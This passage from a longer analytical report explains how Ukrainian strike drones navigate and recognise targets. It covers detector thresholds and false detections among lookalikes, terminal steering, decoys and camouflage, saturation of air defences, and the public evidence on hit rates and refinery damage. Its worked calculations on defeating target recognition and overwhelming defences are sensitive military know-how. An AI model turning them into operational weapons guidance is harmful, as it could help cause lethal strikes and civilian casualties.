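| What people decide before launch | The exact point | The area, and often the kind of target | The type of object and the area |
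| What people decide in flight | Nothing | Which object to hit | Nothing, unless a link lets them step in |
| What the software decides | How to reach the point | Which pixels still belong to the marked object | Which object to hit |
| If the target has left | The drone hits an empty spot | The operator picks another target or turns away | The drone may pick a lookalike |

One drone can combine these methods. It might fly to coordinates, search the area around them, and dive on the original point if it finds nothing.

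### How a detector scores an image

The software that finds objects in a picture is usually a neural network called a detector. Developers train it on thousands of images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around trucks, radars or whatever else it is meant to find. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes and labels match the ones people made.

In flight, the network passes small filters over each camera frame. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels under a flat deck. For each of many overlapping boxes, the network adds up the evidence for each type of object into a total z, which it commonly converts into a score between 0 and 1:

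score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12.

A single truck can produce several high-scoring boxes, which the software has to reduce to one. It divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the ratio is 0.6. If the ratio is high enough, the software treats the two boxes as one object and keeps only the box with the higher score.

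The score is not a reliable probability, although it looks like one. The network can only classify an object as one of the types in its training images or as background, with no option for "something unfamiliar". If those images included missile launchers but no combine harvesters, a harvester may score 0.9 as a launcher.

Distance also limits what a detector can recognise. At 1 km, a camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view covers about 0.9 m per pixel, so a 7 m truck is only 8 pixels long, while an oil tank 40 m across is about 44 pixels wide. At 500 m the truck is 16 pixels long, and a drone flying at 150 km/h is 12 seconds from impact. A lens with a narrower view would show the truck in more detail but cover less ground, so the drone's navigation would have to be more accurate to get the truck into the picture.

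### Confidence thresholds and lookalikes

The software accepts a detection only if its confidence score exceeds a set threshold. Raising the threshold excludes more lookalikes, meaning other objects of similar size and shape, but also makes the software more likely to reject the real target.

How many detections turn out to be right also depends on how many lookalikes are in view. Suppose a detector finds the true target 95% of the time and wrongly accepts 1% of lookalikes. With 50 lookalikes in view, it makes an average of 0.95 correct detections and 0.5 false ones, so 0.95 / 1.45, or about 66%, are right. With 5 lookalikes, it makes only 0.05 false detections on average, and 95% are right. In general,

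share right = d / (d + n × f)

where d is the chance of accepting the true target, f the chance of accepting a given lookalike, and n the number of lookalikes. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher threshold. All its detection and error rates are invented for illustration, and none comes from a Ukrainian system.

| Threshold | Accepts the true target | Accepts a given lookalike | Share right with 5 lookalikes | Share right with 50 lookalikes |
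|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 80% | 28% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95% | 66% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

At the high threshold, one drone in five fails to accept the real target. It then follows a fallback that people chose before launch, which could be to dive on the stored coordinates, keep searching, or lower its threshold until it accepts something.

These calculations assume the true target is still there. If a launcher has driven away since the last satellite photograph, every detection is false. With 50 lookalikes in view at the middle threshold, the chance that the software accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 5 lookalikes, it is about 5%.

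Planners can therefore prevent many wrong choices by shrinking the search area, without changing the software. If 50 lookalikes are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 1 km, a circle with a radius of about 320 m holds only 5 of them. A person who draws a small circle around a known launcher also makes most of the targeting decision, rather than leaving most of it to the detector by sending a drone to look for launchers across a whole district.

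The search area has to be at least as large as the drone's likely navigation error, which can exceed a kilometre after ten minutes without a position fix. The target may also move, and a truck at 40 km/h covers 320 m in under half a minute. Small search areas therefore suit fixed targets such as refineries and depots, while a drone hunting convoys needs either a larger area or a person watching.

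### From a box in the picture to a turn

Once a person or a detector has placed a box around the target, the software converts the box's position into steering. Suppose the box is centred 100 pixels to the right of the middle of the picture. With the camera described above, the target is about 5 degrees to the right of where the drone is pointing. The autopilot turns right, the software measures the offset again in the next frame, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The drone doesn't need to know its distance from the target, and small mistakes don't build up because each new frame shows the remaining error.

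The software measures how the direction to the target changes and steers to stop the change, because pointing straight at the target isn't always enough. In a crosswind, a drone points one way and moves another. A truck driving across its path at 60 km/h covers 200 m in the 12 seconds that the drone needs to fly 500 m, so a drone that keeps pointing at the truck ends up chasing it from behind. Sailors know that they will collide with another vessel if it gets closer while its bearing stays the same, and guided missiles have long used this principle to hit their targets.

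A late detection leaves little room to correct. If a drone can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², about half the pull of gravity, it can shift its path by at most

½ × 5 × t²

in t seconds. From 500 m away it has 12 seconds and can move 360 m sideways. From 100 m it has 2.4 seconds and can move only 14 m. A drone that recognises a tank at 100 m after a navigation error of 50 m will see the tank and still miss it.

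The software also has to track an object whose appearance changes as the drone approaches. The truck that is 8 pixels long at 1 km is nearly 80 pixels long at 100 m, with windows and shadows that weren't visible before. A tracker handles this by repeatedly updating its stored image of the object. If each update includes a little more background, the tracker can drift off the truck and onto whatever is beside it. Dust, smoke and other vehicles passing in front can have the same effect.

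### The Liutyi in 2024

On 13 March 2024, a drone flew past people filming near the Ryazan refinery, more than 500 km from Ukraine, veered left and dived into a tower covered in pipes. CNN's *Ukraine’s AI-enabled drones are trying to disrupt Russia’s energy industry*, published that April, matched the videos to the site. To explain such accuracy, it cited a source close to Ukraine's drone programme, who said that each aircraft carried a computer with satellite and terrain data and could hit within metres of its target under jamming. CNN didn't name the drone model, but Militarnyi's *CNN: Liutyi UAVs are AI-guided* linked the account to the Liutyi.

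It is hard to tell from the CNN account whether the drone recognised its target or only flew to the target's coordinates. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, a British think tank, told CNN that developers train a model to identify both the geography and the target. Identifying the geography is terrain matching, a navigation method. The videos don't settle the question, because a drone with a good position fix could have made the same left turn and dive using coordinates alone.

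A person had probably chosen the tower, whatever the method. Experts told CNN that Ukraine was aiming for distillation units, which are hard to replace, rather than storage tanks. A refinery has many towers, and a detector trained on towers in general could not identify the most important one. Planners could have entered the tower's coordinates or stored a picture of it for the drone to match, much as the Tomahawk missile matched its stored scenes. Either way, the software would have far less discretion than a detector searching for any object of a given type, because it would only be looking for an object that someone had already selected.

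Chris Lincoln-Jones, a former British officer and drone specialist, told CNN that the drones' intelligence was still very low, although they were more autonomous than any earlier drones.

### Doubts in 2025

A year later, the technology had disappointed many of its users. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded in early June that neither side had used AI drones at scale. The machine vision it describes matches target lock, in which the drone memorises an image of a target and follows the target even if it moves. According to the institute, such drones still relied on people to tell targets apart.

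A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025 and said it worked only passably on front-line drones. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 m. The chief executive of another Ukrainian company had blamed weak guidance algorithms in summer 2024. Russia and Ukraine both turned instead to drones that trail an optical fibre. Nobody can jam the fibre, and the drones needed no new software.

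The institute also describes footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show the cause, but it is consistent with the lock shifting from the vehicle to the background.

The manufacturer who called the technology raw also said in the assessment that terminal guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. The assessment doesn't explain why, but these drones fly more steadily than small quadcopters and many attack large, stationary objects, which should make both recognition and steering easier. The manufacturer's remark is one developer's opinion rather than a test result, and it concerns guidance in general, not the ability to choose a target.

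The day before the institute published its assessment, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with small drones launched from trucks near their airfields. Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost their signal, according to a Business Insider story quoted on the Institute for the Study of War's website. Although the bombers were deep inside Russia, the drones flew only a short distance from the trucks, so the attack is weak evidence about what a drone can recognise after flying 1,000 km.

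Ukraine was also testing recognition at longer range. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital transformation minister, announced a carrier drone that could release two smaller attack drones up to 300 km away. Fedorov said the system could find and strike aircraft, air defences and critical infrastructure by itself. The institute judged that the system's real effectiveness and autonomy were unclear because it was still in battlefield trials.

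### Oil tanks, ships and aircraft

A company called X-Drone has developed software to recognise oil tanks, ships and aircraft, according to C.J. Chivers's December 2025 article in the New York Times Magazine, which also describes Vermeer's navigation module. This is the clearest link between automatic recognition and typical deep-strike targets.

How much the software has to decide varies widely between these targets. Oil tanks don't move, and planners can see each one in a satellite photograph. The software may only have to correct the last few metres of an approach to a tank that a person chose. The attacker may not mind if it picks the neighbouring tank, so that tank hardly counts as a lookalike in the calculation above.

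Ships and aircraft move, so a satellite photograph taken yesterday may show a tanker at a berth where a different ship is tied up tonight. A detector trained to find ships could accept either, and it would need much finer training to tell a naval vessel from a ferry. The same problem arises at an airfield that bombers share with passenger jets. In such places, people control what the drone hits mainly through the search area they set and how recent their last photograph is.

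### What the defence ministry described in June 2026

On 11 June 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry gave its fullest public description of automatic target recognition, which covered middle-strike drones. RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports that the systems operate more than 50 km beyond the front line.

An operator flies the drone to a designated area, where software takes over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press. The software searches the video for types of military equipment it has learned to recognise, places a tracking marker on a valid target and steers the drone into a dive. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports the ministry's example of an air-defence position, where the software selects the launcher or radar as the target.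 The ministry calls this "automatic lock-on", but it is automatic target recognition rather than target lock, because no person marks the object.

People still choose the grid and the type of equipment. Neither report gives the size of a grid, although size affects the risk that the drone will pick the wrong target as much as the quality of the detector does. A grid around one air-defence battery in open country contains few lookalikes, while one that covers several kilometres of a busy highway may contain hundreds of civilian trucks.

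The ministry has an interest in making its weapons sound precise, and its description includes no error rates. It also said that Ukrainian forces had quadrupled their destruction of equipment and supply routes at this depth over a few months, but much of that increase could come from using more drones. The journalist David Axe provides independent support for wide use. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), he writes that AI terminal guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to middle-strike drones in 2026, when those drones began hitting supply convoys relentlessly. If he is right, the institute's 2025 finding that nobody used such drones at scale is out of date, at least within about 240 km of the front.

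None of this shows that deep-strike drones work the same way. They usually have no operator to fly them to the right grid square, and at a refinery they need to recognise a building or storage tank rather than a truck.

In June 2026, the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said that drones had chosen and attacked targets without an operator on the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* dates the trials to about two years earlier but also to the 2023 Ukrainian counteroffensive, so the timing is uncertain. According to the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas in *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that it was a test and that the developers never put the system into wider use.

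### Accounts from autumn 2026

By late summer 2026, Ukrainian units were routinely buying software for recognition and terminal guidance. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems using AI and computer vision in combat, more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones, and 46 AI products on the government's online marketplace for weapons. In November 2024, an official spoke of dozens of systems in *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor. Counts of systems are a poor measure of use, because one system may be fitted to ten drones and another to ten thousand. The ministry's stated aim of putting computer vision and AI on every drone covers only the front line.

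The software seems to have improved there. Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, includes praise for AI that detects a target a kilometre away, before the person does, and marks it with a square. The manufacturer the institute cited in 2025 had complained of failures at half that distance. Praise from the field isn't a measured detection rate, but the difference is large.

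Public evidence on deep-strike drones from the same period is mostly inference. According to 24 Kanal's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів* (2026), a report on strikes at 2,000 km, the aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap said on 17 October that all Ukrainian long-range drones now carried AI. He inferred this from the lack of a stable link over Russia.

A hit on a refinery by a drone without a link doesn't prove that the drone recognised its target, because it could have flown to coordinates instead. Photographs of the damage don't show which method it used, and even a high hit rate would be ambiguous evidence when planners choose large, fixed targets.

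The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in September that AI helped drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator (*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, 2026). In 24 Kanal's *Это вопрос времени* (2026), Yurii Humenchuk, the head of Trident Group, called the autonomy of current middle-strike drones a small part of what is possible. According to the same article, the developers describe that autonomy as partial.

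Two programmers with Ukraine's National Guard made a similar distinction in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. One, who goes by "Jack", said that drones could track a target, lock onto it by sight and guide themselves in the final phase, and called this "task-level autonomy". A drone may do each of these tasks well and still be unable to detect that it has locked onto the wrong object.

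### Decoys and striped paint

Engineers call software brittle when it works well in familiar conditions but fails badly after a small change. Russia has an interest in causing such failures in drones' target-recognition software. Euromaidan Press published a photograph of a Russian military vehicle painted in zebra-like stripes, which experts say are meant to confuse models trained on standard shapes and camouflage.

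Stripes break up the vehicle's outline and add strong edges to surfaces that were plain in the network's training images. The effect may not last, because developers can add striped vehicles to the training images once they have enough photographs. The stripes may then help the detector, since civilian trucks rarely have them. Paint also does little to hide the heat of a running engine from an infrared camera. No published test shows how well the stripes work against Ukrainian drones.

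Decoys give the detector false targets that should score highly. An ordinary lookalike might have a 1% chance of fooling the software, but a good inflatable launcher might have a 50% chance. Adding three such decoys to the earlier example with 5 lookalikes raises the average number of false detections from 0.05 to 1.55 and reduces the share of correct detections from 95% to 38%.

The Defence Ministry says its software compares an object's shape, surface and engine heat to tell decoys from real equipment. If these checks cut the chance of accepting each decoy from 50% to 10%, the share of correct detections would recover to 73%. But each check can also reject real targets. For example, a launcher parked for hours has a cold engine, much like a decoy. A heater inside a decoy can also imitate a warm engine.

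Camouflage can also increase the danger to bystanders. Suppose stripes cut the chance of recognising a real military truck from 95% to 50%, while civilian trucks look the same as before. With 50 civilian lookalikes in the search area, the software still makes 0.5 false detections on average, so the share of correct detections falls from 66% to 50%. When the software fails to recognise the military truck, any object it accepts is civilian.

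## How many drones get through, and do they hit what they were sent to hit?

Russia stops most Ukrainian long-range drones before they reach their targets, Michigan Public reports, and good guidance is useful only to those that get through. Ukraine has responded by sending more. Neither side publishes how many drones took off, reached their targets and hit them, so every public success rate is based on partial data.

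### Mass launch, timed attack or swarm?

In a mass launch, many drones take off over the same few hours, and each follows its own stored plan. In a timed attack, planners also choose the take-off times so that the drones arrive together, but all the coordination happens on the ground. In a swarm, the drones exchange information in flight and adjust to one another, so if the defences shoot one down, another might take over its target. News reports often call any large raid a swarm.

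Drones timed to arrive together can look like a swarm to people on the ground. Better evidence of a swarm would be a radio in the wreckage that linked the drone to other drones, or flight tracks showing that one drone changed course when another fell.

Nobody has published evidence that Ukraine's deep-strike drones communicate with each other as a swarm. In September 2024 Rustem Umerov, then defence minister, credited "drone swarm" technology with destroying or damaging over 200 military facilities in Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine hits over 200 military targets in Russia using drones* (2024). That count suggests that many drones flew, but it isn't evidence that they communicated. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from an American think tank, found that swarming had reached only small-scale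 experiments. The technology may have advanced since then, but large raids alone don't show that it has.

Distance would not prevent drones from operating as a swarm, but they would need a link that worked under jamming. By the radio-horizon formula, two drones flying at 100 m have radio line of sight to each other up to 82 km apart, even when both are far beyond their operator's radio range.

### How saturation works

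Saturation means sending more drones than the defences can engage in the time available. It doesn't require the drones to communicate.

Suppose 100 drones approach a target, and the defence engages each one once with an 85% chance of stopping it. On average, 15 arrive. Now suppose the same defence can engage only 60 before it runs out of time or ammunition. It stops 51 of those, and 49 drones arrive: 9 that survived an engagement and 40 that nobody fired at. In general,

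arrivals = N − p × min(N, C)

where N is the number of drones, p the chance of stopping each drone engaged, C the number the defence can engage, and min(N, C) the smaller of N and C. The table uses the same invented values, p = 85% and C = 60.

| Drones sent | Drones engaged | Average number stopped | Average number that arrive | Share that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 15% |
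| 60 | 60 | 51 | 9 | 15% |
| 100 | 60 | 51 | 49 | 49% |
| 200 | 60 | 51 | 149 | 75% |

The calculation assumes that all drones are equally easy to hit, that the defence gets one attempt at each, and that every drone it doesn't stop reaches the target, though in reality some break down or get lost. The calculation also gives only averages. A defence that engaged all 100 drones would usually let between 8 and 22 through if each engagement were independent. Real results should vary more, because one failed radar can let a whole group past.

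The drones that the defence shoots down also fall to the ground, possibly with their warheads intact. In the example, 51 come down short of the target when the defence can engage only 60, and 85 when it can engage every drone.

In ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026), an Associated Press report, Thomas Withington, an associate fellow at RUSI, gave a rule of thumb that about 10% of drones get through and hit their targets. He called it "a game of averages", in which more launches mean more hits. This resembles the first two rows of the table, where the share stays the same and arrivals grow in proportion to launches. Saturation would raise the share as well. National totals can't show whether this is happening, because each site's defenses have their own limit. A thousand drones spread across Russia might not saturate any site, while 100 sent to one refinery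 might.

### How many drones Ukraine sends

On 25 March 2026, Russia's Defence Ministry said it had shot down 389 drones overnight. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia says it shot down almost 400 Ukrainian drones* (2026) described the attack as the largest reported overnight attack on Russian regions and Crimea up to then. The ministry claimed 1,336 on 16 November. On 3 December it claimed 918, according to *Russia says it downed more than 900 Ukrainian drones across the country* (2026) by the independent Russian outlet Meduza. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said 520 drones had flown towards the Moscow area since the previous evening and most had been stopped well before reaching it.

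Nobody independent can check these counts. They may understate the size of an attack because they leave out drones that got through, or overstate it because the ministry has an interest in reporting success and two crews can claim the same drone. The counts also mix different kinds of mission. The December figure covered annexed Crimea, and the governor of Rostov, a region next to occupied Ukraine, reported more than 70 drones shot down there, so many of the drones in such totals may have been on middle strikes.

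A count of interceptions also doesn't give an interception rate. Russia stopped 95% of the drones on 3 December if 50 others got through, but 70% if 400 did. According to ABC News, official reports on the November attack didn't give the number of drones that hit their targets.

Monthly estimates show the same growth. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Now Leads in Deep Strikes* (2026), citing Ukraine's Air Force and Russia's Defence Ministry, puts the number of drones launched at Russia at over 1,000 in August 2024, 3,000 in July 2025 and 7,000 in March 2026. Since Ukraine's Air Force reports on drones launched at Ukraine, the totals for Ukrainian drones probably come largely from Russian interception claims and share their biases.

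Ukrainian sources also describe rapid growth. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) says that Ukraine used six times as many long-range drones in 2025 as in 2024. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drones every day* (2026) reports, based on open-source data, that Ukraine had caught up with Russia in the number of deep strikes launched. The exact numbers are doubtful, but both governments describe a large increase despite having different reasons to exaggerate.

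### What the 356,000 figure counts

In *Unmanned Systems Forces Are a Fundamental Guarantor of Ukraine’s Security* (2026), published on the President of Ukraine's website, Zelensky credits the Unmanned Systems Forces with striking more than 356,000 Russian targets in a year. This branch of the military operates many kinds of drones, most of them near the front. Michigan Public's NPR report also attributes the figure to Zelensky, but says that long-range drones struck the targets.

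*350,000 Targets Destroyed* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian broadcaster Pryamyi, gives a breakdown of targets from the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi. His total of about 350,000 includes 817 tanks, 4,890 artillery pieces, 29,903 reconnaissance drones and 10,848 drone launch points. The branch flew more than 1.65 million missions to hit them.

Deep strikes could account for only a small part of that total. The branch reported 2,359 deep-strike missions in June 2026, which it presented as a new peak. A year at that pace would come to about 28,000 missions, less than a tenth of the number of targets claimed.

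Even for the front line, official totals depend on what counts as a target. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) includes about 167,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in its count of "verified strikes". Units earn points for each confirmed strike and can exchange them for equipment. Requiring confirmation should limit invented hits, but the points give units a reason to claim as many as they can.

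### Success rates of about 10%

Fire Point has given the most specific success rate for a deep-strike drone. Its chief executive, Terekh, told a conference in June 2026 that about 70% of FP-1s had succeeded at first, but that the rate had fallen to 10% (Trimble, 2026, *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*). He described a "rat race" with Russia, whose air defences had adapted. There were early signs of recovery, but Terekh gave no newer figure.

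The 10% figure is more believable than the 70%, because companies rarely volunteer that their product's success rate has fallen so far. It also agrees with Withington's rule of thumb. But neither Terekh nor Withington published the launches and hits behind the number, and Withington's November estimate could partly reflect what Terekh had said in June.

Trimble's report also doesn't define success. If it means hitting the target, the rate combines three things:

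success rate = r × s × a

where r is the share of drones that reach the defended area, s the share of those that survive the defences, and a the share of survivors that hit the target. Suppose r is 90%. If only 13% of the drones that reach the defences survive them, but 85% of the survivors hit, the success rate is about 10%. It is also about 10% if 45% survive and only a quarter of them hit. In the first case better terminal guidance would barely help, while in the second it could more than triple the number of hits.

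*No longer a peaceful rear* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the Unmanned Systems Forces' figures for June 2026, which seem at first to allow a comparison of success at different distances.

| Distance behind the front | Missions | Targets hit | Targets per 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–150 km | 2,747 | 1,265 | 46 |
| 150–300 km | 3,406 | 1,682 | 49 |
| 500–2,000 km | 2,359 | 172 facilities | 7 |

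The 7 per 100 for deep strikes is close to Terekh's 10%, but it counts facilities struck rather than drones that hit. If 20 drones hit one refinery, that may count as one facility. The branch also says it struck the 172 facilities together with other parts of the military, whose drones may have contributed to the total. At shorter range, a single truck may count as a target. The sevenfold gap between deep and shorter-range strikes therefore reflects different ways of counting as well as longer flights, stronger defences and less reliable links to an operator.

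### What independent evidence confirms

Some of the best independent evidence comes from videos whose locations analysts have identified. Meduza's *Ukraine’s long-range strikes are reaching twice as deep* (2026) analysed such records from the GeoConfirmed project, excluding occupied territory and everything within 100 km of Ukrainian-held ground. It counted reports close together in time and place as one strike, and found an average of 35 strikes a month in 2025 and 32 a month in 2026, up to May. The median distance of the targets rose from 400 km in May 2025 to 800 km in May 2026.

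The number of strikes therefore stayed about the same while the number of drones apparently more than doubled. Based on UNITED24 Media's totals, there were about 90 drones per confirmed strike in July 2025 and about 220 in March 2026. Better Russian defences could explain the change, which would fit Terekh's account. Ukraine may also have sent more drones to each target. Meduza's method can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts one drone at a depot and a hundred over a city as one strike each.

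Videos have a further bias, because bystanders are much more likely to film an explosion in Moscow than one at a remote depot. Official Russian reports fill only some of the gaps. Meduza found that many officially reported strikes had no matching video, and many filmed strikes were missing from the official reports.

Satellite images can confirm individual claims. *Fire Point hails FP-1 UAV success in St Petersburg strikes* (Rozouvan, Dee and colleagues, 2026) reports Fire Point's claim to Janes, a defence publisher, that FP-1s made at least 20 successful strikes in St Petersburg on 3 June 2026. An image from the satellite company Vantor shows crews fighting a fire on one of the claimed targets, the warship Boikiy, in dry dock. President Vladimir Putin also acknowledged damage from attacks on the city that month. This is good evidence that drones hit the ship, but it doesn't confirm all 20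 strikes or show how many drones missed.

A satellite image published in November shows the results of repeated attacks on an oil pumping station near Samara. Vivdych (2026), in *Five strikes, 34 tanks hit*, reports that Ukraine had hit 34 tanks there in five strikes. Such images show what the drones hit but not which coordinates the planners entered, so if a drone missed its assigned tank and hit the next one, outsiders would count it as a success.

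### Measuring damage from the heat of a refinery

A fire may not put a refinery out of action. Meduza's *What really happens after Ukraine strikes a Russian oil refinery?* (2026) used 30 m resolution thermal images from the German company Constellr to see which parts of two refineries were still running. Processing units run hot day and night, so a unit that cools has probably stopped.

Weather also changes the temperature, so Meduza compared each unit with its surroundings:

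change = (unit − surroundings) after the strike − (unit − surroundings) before it

If a unit was 12°C warmer than its surroundings before a strike and 9°C warmer afterwards, the change is −3°C, even if a heatwave warmed the whole district in between.

A drone hit AVT-6, a large distillation unit at the Kstovo refinery east of Moscow, on 20 May 2026. The unit's average temperature fell by 3°C, and it was still cold in July. Two units that depended on it also stopped, but the other distillation units kept running. Drones attacked AVT-6 again on 2 July. Two attacks on the same unit in six weeks suggest that Ukraine can direct drones at a chosen part of a refinery, but they don't show how many drones that takes.

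Industry sources had told Reuters that a June attack damaged a neighbouring unit, AVT-5, but in the images AVT-5 still appeared to be running at its normal temperature. The images also showed that another unit had shut down, although no damage to it had been publicly reported. A drone may have hit it, or it may have run short of material to process.

The second refinery, in Moscow, shows the limits of the method. Drones hit its main distillation unit on 16 June, and almost the whole plant was cold in a satellite image from 27 July. Yet fuel sales from the railway station linked to the refinery had resumed in late June. The plant may have been shut only briefly around the time the image was taken, or the fuel may have come from elsewhere. Meduza could not tell which from a single image taken after the strike.

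Other analysts estimate the cost of the damage. Meduza's *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian energy targets* (2025) describes an investigation by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, and the Ukrainian project Frontelligence Insight. The investigators used more than 100 satellite images and estimated the damage to Russian energy sites at about $700 million for September 2024 to mid-February 2025. Frontelligence Insight's *Melting the Steel and Black Gold* also rated strikes by how severe the damage was and how important the target was. Both approaches measure the harm done by the drones that hit, but not the share of launched drones that did so.

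### How much refining did Russia lose?

Estimates for autumn 2026 range from about 30% to 60%, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 30%, 10 November | Industry sources, via Reuters | Capacity of the refineries hit since late October |
| 45%, 18 November | Industry sources, via Reuters | Fall in the amount of oil refined since late October |
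| About 60%, all of November | Militarnyi | Capacity affected by recorded attacks |
| Over half, 6 December | Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi | Capacity "crippled" |

Meduza's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the agency's report, gives the 30% figure, and Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) gives the 45% figure. Some of the difference between them is real growth, because the attacks had disrupted 15 of Russia's 35 largest refineries by 18 November, up from nine the week before. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) gives the 60% figure, and Fenbert's *Destroying Russian ballistic missile launchers, disabling oil refineries* (2026) reports Drapatyi's claim.

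The total capacity of the refineries hit can greatly overstate the capacity lost. If drones destroy one of a refinery's five equal distillation units, the whole plant counts as affected although four-fifths of its distillation capacity remains. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Struck Russia's 20 Largest Oil Refineries in 2026* (2026) reports hits on all 20 between January and November. This shows how far the drones can reach, but the refineries may not all have been out of action at once.

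A fall in the amount of oil refined is more informative, but we need to know what level it was measured from. Russia can process 930,000 tonnes of crude oil a day and was processing about 700,000 at the end of October. The 45% fall would leave about 385,000 tonnes a day if the sources measured it from the October level, or about 510,000 if they measured it from full capacity.

Refineries can also recover quickly. Vakulenko judged the damage serious but probably not critical in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?* (October 2025). According to Meduza's May 2026 analysis, offline capacity peaked at 1.6 million barrels a day in mid-September 2025 and was back to normal by late October, although the attacks continued. Meduza concluded that the industry had learned to repair units or bring spare ones into use. The losses in November 2026 were clearly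 large, but they may not last.

### Russia's air defence overhaul

The attacks on refineries and transport led Russia to begin overhauling its air defences in 2026. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, promised that by November a new system would counter drones across the country, from the front line to the deep rear. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) explains that such a system needs various sensors to find the drones, weapons cheap enough to use against them, and a computer network that combines the sensors' data and assigns each drone to a weapon.

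Russia's older air defense systems were designed mainly to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles, Withington says, and their missiles usually cost too much to fire at cheap drones. Russia is therefore trying to mass-produce gun turrets whose shells explode near a drone, so they don't need a direct hit. It has also adapted the Yolka, a small interceptor drone that rams its target, for use against long-range drones. The Yolka carries no warhead, so the drone it hits may fall damaged but largely whole.

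Finding the drones over such a large country is harder still. Even a radar on a tower or hill may detect a low-flying drone only a few kilometres away. A radar that detects drones within 5 km covers about 79 square kilometres, and a drone flying straight at it at 150 km/h crosses that distance in two minutes. Covering the roughly 4 million square kilometres of European Russia would take about 50,000 such radars, even without overlap. Russia is buying small radars from China and developing its own, but a dense network around important sites is much more realistic than complete coverage.

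By Belousov's deadline, the defences were still letting many drones through. In November Russia claimed a record number of interceptions in one night, while refinery output fell sharply and a drone damaged the heavily defended Kerch Bridge to Crimea. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the defences were working very effectively but that no system could fully protect against such massive strikes. Both statements could be true. If Russia stopped 90% of 1,500 drones, 150 would get through, compared with 120 if it stopped 70% of 400.

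Ukraine's experience also suggests that the overhaul will have limited results. According to Meduza, Ukraine has built a layered system on the same principles and still can't fully protect its troops or cities. Terekh's account of the FP-1 suggests that Russian defences can improve a lot without stopping the campaign, as long as Ukraine can keep adding drones.

### Does better guidance raise the hit rate?

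No public data isolate the effect of visual navigation or automatic terminal guidance on deep strikes. The best-known figure comes from a CSIS paper, which says autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS based the paper on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, rather than on a controlled test. The paper deals mostly with small front-line drones, whose attacks often fail because the pilot loses the link or makes a mistake. Deep-strike drones mostly fly pre-programmed routes, and a pilot steers the last part only where a link is available, so they probably have less to gain from avoiding these failures.

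The FP-1's success rate fell from 70% to 10% while Fire Point was developing new generations of navigation that works without GPS. Russian air defences improved over the same period, and their effect was large enough to hide any benefit from better guidance.

Later results will be no easier to interpret. Fire Point's drones had begun to receive AI systems by June 2026, but the company won't disclose what they do, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian defence company Fire Point presents upgraded FP-1/2 drones with extended range* (2026). The same round of upgrades was extending the FP-1's range from 1,650 to 2,700 km. If the drone's success rate recovers, the cause could be the software, a longer route around defended areas, better planning or a shortage of Russian ammunition.

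A fair test would send many drones on the same missions and choose at random which ones received the new guidance. Suppose 15% of drones reach the target, and the guidance raises the share of those drones that hit it from 60% to 90%. With 100 drones in each group, the average would be 9 hits without the guidance and 13.5 with it, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. Each group would need about 400 drones for the expected gap to be twice the typical random variation.

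Ukraine launches enough drones to run such a comparison, and its military may already have the answer. Outsiders can study only the hits they can see, which come from the small share of drones that got through. They know much less about where the others came down.

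## Why have Ukrainian drones come down in NATO countries?

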